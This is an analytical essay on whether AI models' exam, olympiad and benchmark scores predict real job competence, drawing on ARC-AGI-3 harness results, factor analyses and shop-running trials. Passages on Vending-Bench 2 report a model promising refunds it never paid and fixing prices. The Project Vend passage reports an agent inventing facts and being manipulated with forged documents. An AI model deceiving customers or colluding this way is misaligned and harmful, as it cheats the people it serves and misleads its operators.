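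These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. Defining a concept also seems to be rather weak evidence of understanding it, since many students can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. The rhyme example is harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to imagine a person making that combination of mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that abilities are related to one another differently in models than in people. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, cites a finding that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't vary in the same patterns as people's. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reported that models with strong results on established reasoning and language tests had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The paper argues that these tasks also test reasoning, because working out patterns from meaning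 is part of most of what people call reasoning.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates must pass to practise. The Uniform Bar Exam, the version used, is half multiple choice and half written work. GPT-4 scored 298 points, and most states that use the exam require 270.

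The examiners don't publish percentiles, so GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam was an estimate. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez traced that estimate to charts from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank against other groups of candidates.

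| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam had marked the essays, so the right-hand column is the least certain. Those researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

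GPT-4's uneven performance is the more lasting result. Among people who had passed, it ranked well above the middle on the multiple-choice questions and near the bottom on the essays, although lawyers spend far more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and a newer model's percentile might be beyond dispute. Martínez's other doubts about the exam would still apply, namely that it tests general law that no single state applies, and that its multiple-choice questions don't resemble legal work.

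It isn't clear that the bar exam predicts good lawyering even in people. A study in Nevada compared new lawyers' exam results with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reported that the multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The written parts did no better overall, though they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings. Everyone in the study had become a lawyer. This range restriction is a serious problem, because people who failed badly might have been much worse at the work. Nevada has changed its exam anyway, as part of a new licensing process that its Supreme Court approved in May 2025 and that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

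### Medical exams and patients

Medical exams are better predictors. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared American doctors' scores on the internal medicine certification exam with their patients' outcomes. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8 percent fewer deaths within seven days and 9.3 percent fewer readmissions. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training predicted neither outcome.

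Some of the researchers work for ABIM, the board that sets the exam, as Medical Xpress (2024) noted. Better doctors may also find jobs at better hospitals. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a follow-up that dealt with this second problem by comparing doctors within the same hospital. The follow-up covered more than 260,000 hospital stays and used a different test, which doctors take after they have qualified. Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, gives the difference in deaths between the top and bottom quarters of scorers as 8 percent again.

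All of these doctors had been through medical school and years of supervised work with patients. The exam distinguishes between people who already know how to take a history, examine someone and call for help. The study included no candidates without that training, so it doesn't show how they would do.

Language models are such candidates. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, comes close to testing what happens. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom doctor-written descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

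| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well people would do using the models, and neither did tests in which another model played the patient.

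The transcripts suggest that users and models both contributed to the poor results. Many users left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion. When two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full description, the models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time.

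The reply supports the models' knowledge but not their competence as doctors. Patients leave out important details because they don't know which ones are important, so a doctor is supposed to ask whether the headache came on suddenly, and to make sure the patient understands how urgent it is. If a doctor knew the textbook but identified the problem in only a third of consultations, her patients' omissions wouldn't be an adequate excuse. Exam questions don't test whether she can draw out the relevant facts, because they supply them all.

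The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking questions. Also, not every medical use requires a model to interview the public. A doctor using the model can supply the skills it lacks.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a test in which 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases. The language model they used was right on about 86 percent of the questions from which the researchers drew the cases. The researchers didn't warn the doctors that some of its answers and citations would be wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A model used this way can be useful without being able to do the job itself, provided that the doctor can recognize its wrong answers.

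## Whether one general ability explains scores across benchmarks

The imaginary AI systems in the last section had two unrelated abilities, but a real language model that does well on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) usually does well on others, even in quite different subjects. If a single general ability explains this, a contest medal is also evidence about the other things that ability affects, perhaps including job performance.

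Epoch AI measured the pattern with rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models on two benchmarks. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

### One scale for models and tests

It is hard to compare models directly, because most have taken only some of the benchmarks, and the older benchmarks are now too easy to separate good models. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by putting all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. They assume that

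$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is shallower for benchmarks whose questions vary more in difficulty.

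A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

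On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is

$$\sigma\big(1\times(1.60-0)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.60}}\approx 0.83,$$

or 83 percent. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93 percent, so WinoGrande barely separates two models released more than two years apart. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score about 3 percent and GPT-5 about 65 percent.

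Using one number per model, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also predicted the time horizons that the research organisation METR had measured on software tasks, which were not part of the index's data. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithms of those time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

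Companies might inflate their scores on the benchmarks they advertise, and the common factor would then partly reflect marketing. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and once from benchmarks on which they hadn't. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher, equal to two to three months of progress at recent rates, but that gap could easily be chance. Publishing a score is only a rough sign that a company trained for the test, but the result is still some evidence that the index measures more than preparation for famous benchmarks.

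### A second dimension

The formula assumes a single ability, so its success can't show whether there are others. Researchers can look for them with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the data behind the index in late 2025. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, as one would expect of a general ability. Epoch AI gives no percentage for the second component and describes it as only borderline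 significant.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Open-ended tasks on a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | −0.26 |
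| VPCT | Predict physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high score on this component does better than its general capability would suggest on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps, and worse on mathematics and vision. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Simulated office work is at one end of the component and mathematics is at the other, which makes it harder to predict job performance from olympiad results. But this component is much weaker than the general one, and it might not appear in a different sample of models.

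Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

In the deep world, whatever produced the medals would also make a model better at jobs nobody had trained it to do. In the contingent world, a model would get better at bookkeeping only after someone had paid for bookkeeping tasks to train it on. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The experiments on transfer from training are more direct evidence, and they suggest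 something between the two worlds.

### How generations create a correlation

Even a very strong correlation across models can be useless for choosing between them. Suppose three older models and three newer ones each have one score for contests and another for doing a job.

| Model | Contest score | Job score |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20 | 12 |
| Older B | 25 | 10 |
| Older C | 30 | 8 |
| Newer A | 80 | 42 |
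| Newer B | 85 | 40 |
| Newer C | 90 | 38 |

The average contest score is 55 and the average job score is 25. Writing $x$ for the contest scores and $y$ for the job scores, the correlation across all six models is

$$r=\frac{\sum (x-55)(y-25)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-55)^2\,\sum (y-25)^2}}=\frac{2660}{\sqrt{5500\times 1366}}\approx 0.97.$$

Within each generation the correlation is −1, because the models that are better at contests are worse at the job. A straight line fitted to all six models predicts that Newer C will score about five points higher at the job than Newer A, but Newer C scores four points lower. The rank correlation across all six models, the kind Epoch AI used, is 0.54, which is less extreme but still has the wrong sign for choosing among the newer models.

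The high correlation in this example comes entirely from the gap between generations. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which could raise both contest and job scores even if neither ability helps the other. Contest scores can still help predict whether the next generation will be better at the job, as long as developers keep improving both kinds of performance.

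Epoch AI acknowledges that its real correlations have this problem. The METR results in its data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the common factor is due to release dates. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The common factor, measured as the first component, accounted for 90 percent of the variance before he removed the trend over time and 77 percent afterwards.

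The fact that newer models are better therefore doesn't fully explain the common factor. Models that beat the trend on one of these benchmarks tended to beat it on the others, the opposite of what happens in the imaginary example. However, the five benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and writing short programs. These are all short, checkable tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model with unusually good contest scores for its age will also be unusually good at a job.

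Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among models from the next six months, and 64 percent among later models. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models respectively. With only four models, even random scores could easily produce a first component that explains more than half of the variance.

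His evidence of trade-offs between abilities has a similar weakness. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, the remainders of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24, but removing the component would produce a value close to that whatever the data. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it makes each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that vary about equally and add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. These were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programs.

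### Size, and the top of the ranking

In *AI Cartography*, the other large analysis from 2026, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues point to model size as a source of the common factor. They examined answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including one in which each benchmark measures a separate ability and one in which a single ability explains all the results. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a smaller factor specific to each benchmark.

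The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. Most of the specific factors hardly changed with size, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. A large model that beats a small one on a science benchmark may therefore do so more because of its general ability than because of any particular skill in science. Some of the specific factors depended more on training. For example, models trained to follow instructions tended to score better on a test of following explicit instructions but worse on one of "soft" reasoning.

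Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor instead of by their average scores. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 in the top 1 percent did. The ranking is dependable overall, but mostly not at the very top. Many of the ranked models were variants of the same few originals, and none was a leading commercial system, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

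Something similar is likely at the frontier, because the best models are so close together. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models on their scale were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart. When models are that close, their particular strengths can matter more than their general capability. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test of working out where pictures were taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

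For a company that wants software repaired, a test of software repair is therefore a better guide than a mathematics score or a general index. Personnel psychologists give employers much the same advice about people. A large rise in contest scores over several years is good evidence that models have improved at many other things too. But a current model's lead of a few points in mathematics is little reason to expect it to be better at accounting.

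### Which tests and models get counted

A common factor can reflect only the tests used to calculate it. If a school examined ten subjects entirely by multiple choice, the marks would partly reflect a shared skill at multiple choice, and analysing them could not separate that skill from general ability. Benchmarks have a similar bias. Tom Adamczewski, who develops them at Epoch AI, says that in basically all traditional benchmarks an algorithm checks whether the answers are correct. Ho and colleagues also concede that benchmarks often lack realism and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

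Even popular benchmarks can cover some concepts much more than others. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used a tool that identifies concepts in a model's internal activity as it reads test questions. Across ten benchmarks, a small number of concepts, including English Premier League football, got most of the coverage. One of the least covered was maintaining professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. The main results come from a small model, and software labeled the concepts, so the results are only a rough guide. They are a reason to distrust averages across benchmarks, but they don't show that scores on a broader set of tests would have less in common.

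Ho and colleagues left out systems that were heavily optimised for one benchmark, since these would distort the index. The same rule would exclude AlphaProof and Nvidia's specialised contest systems. The correlations therefore describe general-purpose models, and they would probably be weaker if the data included many specialised systems. Whether they apply to a system that won a medal depends on which kind of system it is.

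Defenders of a general factor can point out that agentic benchmarks have positive weights on it, as short-question benchmarks do. In Epoch AI's analysis, the weights on the first component were 0.28 for a practice version of the AIME, 0.27 for Balrog, in which models play games, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, in which they repair programs someone else wrote. GSO-Bench, in which models make software run faster, had a weight of 0.22. This is the best statistical evidence that contest mathematics and work-like tasks have something in common. Models that do well at the AIME tend to be better at repairing programs, even though that takes many steps.

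The reply is much stronger for software than for other work. The Agent Company, OSWorld and OSUniverse are not among the 12 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists as making up 80 percent of the first component's weight, but they have three of the largest weights on the second component. Many agentic benchmarks also have clear instructions and an automatic check, and agentic benchmarks as a group are a poor match for the labour market.

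Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, has suggested a better test of generality. Researchers would keep two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of dull office temp work and one of video games, and check whether models improved on both at the same time. The test could still mislead, because a developer might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the secret benchmarks.

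## Failures at simple games, shop-keeping and visual puzzles

Correlations describe models on average, so a model near the top of every ranking can still fail at a task most people finish in ten minutes. Sceptics have collected many such failures. They argue that a model with a general ability to reason would solve an easy puzzle it had never seen, so if a medal-winning model fails one, the medal measured something narrower. This argument holds only if the model failed because it reasoned badly. It may instead have failed because it couldn't see the puzzle clearly, or because the software around it kept deleting its notes. And sometimes the model that failed is weaker than the one that won the medal.

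### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a key, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work it out. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 of the games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 harder games that the foundation keeps private.

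Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so the claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that some testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48 percent on the public games.

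That figure is low partly because the scoring is strict. A player's score depends on how few actions they need, compared with the median person who finished the same level. If the median person needs $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the player needs $a_l$, the player's mark $e_l$ for that level is $(h_l/a_l)^2$, up to a maximum of 1.15. By the rule set out in *Schema* (2026), a player who finishes the first $k$ levels of a game with $L$ levels then scores

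$$\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{L(L+1)},\ \frac{2\,(e_1+2e_2+\dots+k\,e_k)}{L(L+1)}\right).$$ Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive, and later levels count for more. The first term stops a player who was very fast on a few levels from making up for the levels they never finished. Suppose a model finishes four of six levels and needs twice as many actions as the median person each time. Each of those levels earns a quarter of full marks, so the model scores $0.25\times 10/21$, or about 12 percent.

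When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the revised paper of April. Even allowing for the strict formula, the models had hardly got past the tutorials. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at human speed earns 1/21, or almost 5 percent, for that game, so a model could score 0.5 percent overall by doing that in one game out of ten.

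The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games. In one game, Opus 4.7 quickly found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, because the level happened to be forgiving. On the second level it kept clicking on targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

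In *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Decoder expected this analysis to encourage critics who see language models as sophisticated pattern matchers. The Breakout mistake does look like what those critics describe. But the recordings show what the models did under one setup, and the setup turned out to matter a great deal.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what she says when she is tired or interrupted. The same distinction applies to models. One way to tell the two apart is to improve the test conditions without teaching the model anything about the task. If the score rises a lot, the model had more ability than the first test suggested.

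For an AI agent, the test conditions are mostly the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, so an agent's score always measures the two together. But a harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize found this out before the release, when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness.

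The jump to 97.1 percent shows that the model could read the grids, so poor presentation can't explain all of its failures. ARC Prize also concluded that scores achieved with custom harnesses are weak evidence of general ability, because the harnesses help only on games like those they were designed for. It therefore ran the official test with a minimal interface and the same short prompt for every model.

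In July 2026 OpenAI found that this interface deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it lost the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect working out the game again on every turn. OpenAI then reran it, keeping the reasoning and summarising the record when it grew too long (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

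OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark and allowed general settings that every customer can use. This distinction seems right, because the human testers remembered their earlier thoughts and nobody counted that as outside help.

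Missing memory accounted for 25 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, but not for all of it. With OpenAI's preferred settings, on the easier public games, the model still scored ten points below the company's own estimate for the average tester.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next model in September 2026, using both kinds of interface. In the standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter harness uses the developer's own methods, which here are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows scores on the 55 non-public games at four of the six reasoning settings.

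| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters in the adapter but matters a lot in the standard harness, presumably because the model has to reconstruct so much on each turn there, although it is odd that the model did better with no effort than with low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement that a change of harness doesn't explain.

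The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores is harder to classify. The standard harness supplied everything needed to solve the games, so the model lost those points by writing inadequate notes. Knowing what to write down for a reader who will remember nothing else is a real ability, which people use whenever they hand over a job at the end of a shift. But the human testers didn't have to rely on such notes, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, and it is closer to what a paying customer would use.

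In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. It had thought that AI systems might need far more actions than people even when they finished a game, and it says this is still true of brute-force methods. People were cheaper, though. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game plus $5 for each one they finished.

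### Pokémon, and help from the harness

The early Pokémon runs showed similar problems in a much longer game. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played Pokémon Red, a children's game that people usually finish in 25 to 30 hours. The model often misread the screen, walked into walls and forgot where it had been, and it spent about three days in one early cave.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, that May. An independent engineer had built its harness, which gave the model a text map of the places it had visited and used separate copies of the model to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Google's technical report put the first complete run at about 813 hours and a second at about half that. The model spent much of that time thinking, so the hours aren't directly comparable with a person's. The map is a more important caveat,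 because it did part of the remembering and navigating that Claude had failed at. Finishing the game therefore didn't show that Gemini could do these things unaided.

By July 2026 that help was no longer necessary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a harness that gave it only the picture on the screen. That same month, the model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Memory settings explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the internet is full of Pokémon guides, whereas ARC Prize designs its games to be unlike existing ones. OpenAI also mentions a success at Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, but because it is a sequel, it is more familiar than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

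### Running a shop

Running a shop is more like a job than playing a game is, because a shopkeeper deals with suppliers and customers who have their own interests. In February 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Over months of simulated time, it finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. None of these steps is difficult on its own. The agent's score is its net worth at the end.

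Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person in a single five-hour session. One person's result is a weak baseline, and Claude's runs were uneven. In the worst one, it ended with less than it started with. Models sometimes assumed that a delivery had arrived because it was due, tried to stock the missing goods, and then behaved erratically. One decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

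Lost memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. These runs were far longer than the text a model can take in at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory filled up. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in ARC-AGI-3, these look like an inability to recover from a small mistake. An olympiad doesn't test this, because a contestant who goes wrong can start the proof again.

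Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the real thing. In Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, while people did the physical work. It lost money. Anthropic's account describes several kinds of error:

- It sold at a loss. Employees jokingly asked for cubes of tungsten, and the model stocked them and quoted prices below cost without checking.
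- It ignored an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and the model said only that it would bear the request in mind.
- It invented facts. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and at one point claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.
- It gave in to customers. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed, announced an end to discounts, and was offering them again within days.

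Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these errors. A second phase, which it described in December 2025, partly supports this. It used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added a customer database, better stock records and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Losing weeks became rare, but the agent remained easy to manipulate. It was ready to sign a contract for future onions at a fixed price until someone told it that American law forbids this. At the Wall Street Journal, where Andon Labs installed a similar machine, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, partly by using forged company documents, and it lost more than $1,000.

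Forgetting what an item cost is a memory failure, which a database fixes. But better records would not have helped when the agent believed a customer who said that everything was free that day, because it had the relevant facts and gave them too little weight.

Scores in the simulation kept rising. A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of about $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, far more than either model made.

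Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which makes this less surprising, but most employers would dismiss a manager who followed them so literally. A higher score on Vending-Bench 2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is closer to being able to do the job.

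### Puzzles for the eye

*BabyVision* (2026) argues that models develop in the opposite order to people, who learn to see long before they learn algebra. It tests models on 388 questions of 22 kinds, which cover fine differences between shapes, following lines, picturing objects in space and recognising patterns. A typical question shows several tangled lines and asks which one leads to which end. Adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, below six-year-olds. Newer models may well have improved on that score.

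Some of the difficulty could come from having to answer in words. A child can trace a tangled line with a finger, but a model has to describe the line's path in text, which is hard. Drawing is the natural way to solve many of the puzzles, so *BabyVision* includes a second test in which models answer by producing an image. The paper, however, attributes the failures to weak basic vision.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text to see how much of their difficulty was visual. People needed fewer steps than AI systems in the original games, but not in the text versions. This suggests that the originals were easier for people partly because they could see the grid. But some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions couldn't reproduce them exactly and may have been different games.

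A model that is bad at interpreting images can sometimes make up for it with calculation. On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, for example, the medal-winning models used paragraphs of algebra to prove a step that people can see in the picture. Epoch AI had noticed the same weak spatial intuition in Grok 4. Newer models do something similar in games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated ARC-AGI-3 games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. Astra kept notes of coordinates, lengths and planned moves in a shorthand it had devised for each game.

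Solving Problem 1 was evidence that these models are good at algebra, whereas in a person it would be some evidence of good spatial sense. The difference in method doesn't much matter if the answer is right, but it limits what one can infer from that answer. Algebra works well on a grid of cells, which a model can write down exactly, and probably less well on a photograph of a crowded shelf.

### Whether the medallists themselves failed

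Many of the best-known failures involved models that had not won medals, so they don't show whether medal-winning models would fail in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran Anthropic's shop, was one of the six models that scored below 5 percent on the 2025 US olympiad. The systems that won gold at the IMO that summer were unreleased, so outsiders could not test them. Google's public Deep Think model failed all six times Epoch AI ran it on an older olympiad problem, but it wasn't the version that had won gold.

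In 2026 companies released models that could reach medal-level olympiad scores, so the same named model can be compared on olympiads and ARC-AGI-3. The olympiad results in this table are those reported earlier from MathArena, Cline and Anthropic, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores were obtained with the minimal interface.

| Model | Olympiad result in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% at the US olympiad | 0.50% |
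| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% at the US olympiad | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% at the US olympiad | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% at the US olympiad | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 out of 42 at the IMO (best of several attempts) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 out of 42 at the IMO (four times in a row) | 30.16% |

Reasoning settings varied. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, notes that the foundation had time to test that model only at high effort, not maximum. But no plausible change of setting would turn 0.20 percent into a good score. In the spring of 2026, a medal-level model could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs and still be almost helpless in a game that some members of the public finished in minutes.

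Memory probably explains some of these failures. A model writes an olympiad proof in one long stretch of reasoning, so it never has to recall what it thought an hour earlier, before fifty interruptions. In the games, the minimal interface interrupted the model after every move. A contest therefore could not have revealed this weakness, which would show up in a long project at work.

### Do the gaps close?

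Proponents reply that models will overcome any cited failure within months. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low ARC-AGI-3 scores would matter little once models had better memory. Astra's results came out less than two months later. ARC Prize's *Results* for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, so three companies now have models with perfect or near-perfect scores. The table gives one figure per model and doesn't separate the two harnesses.

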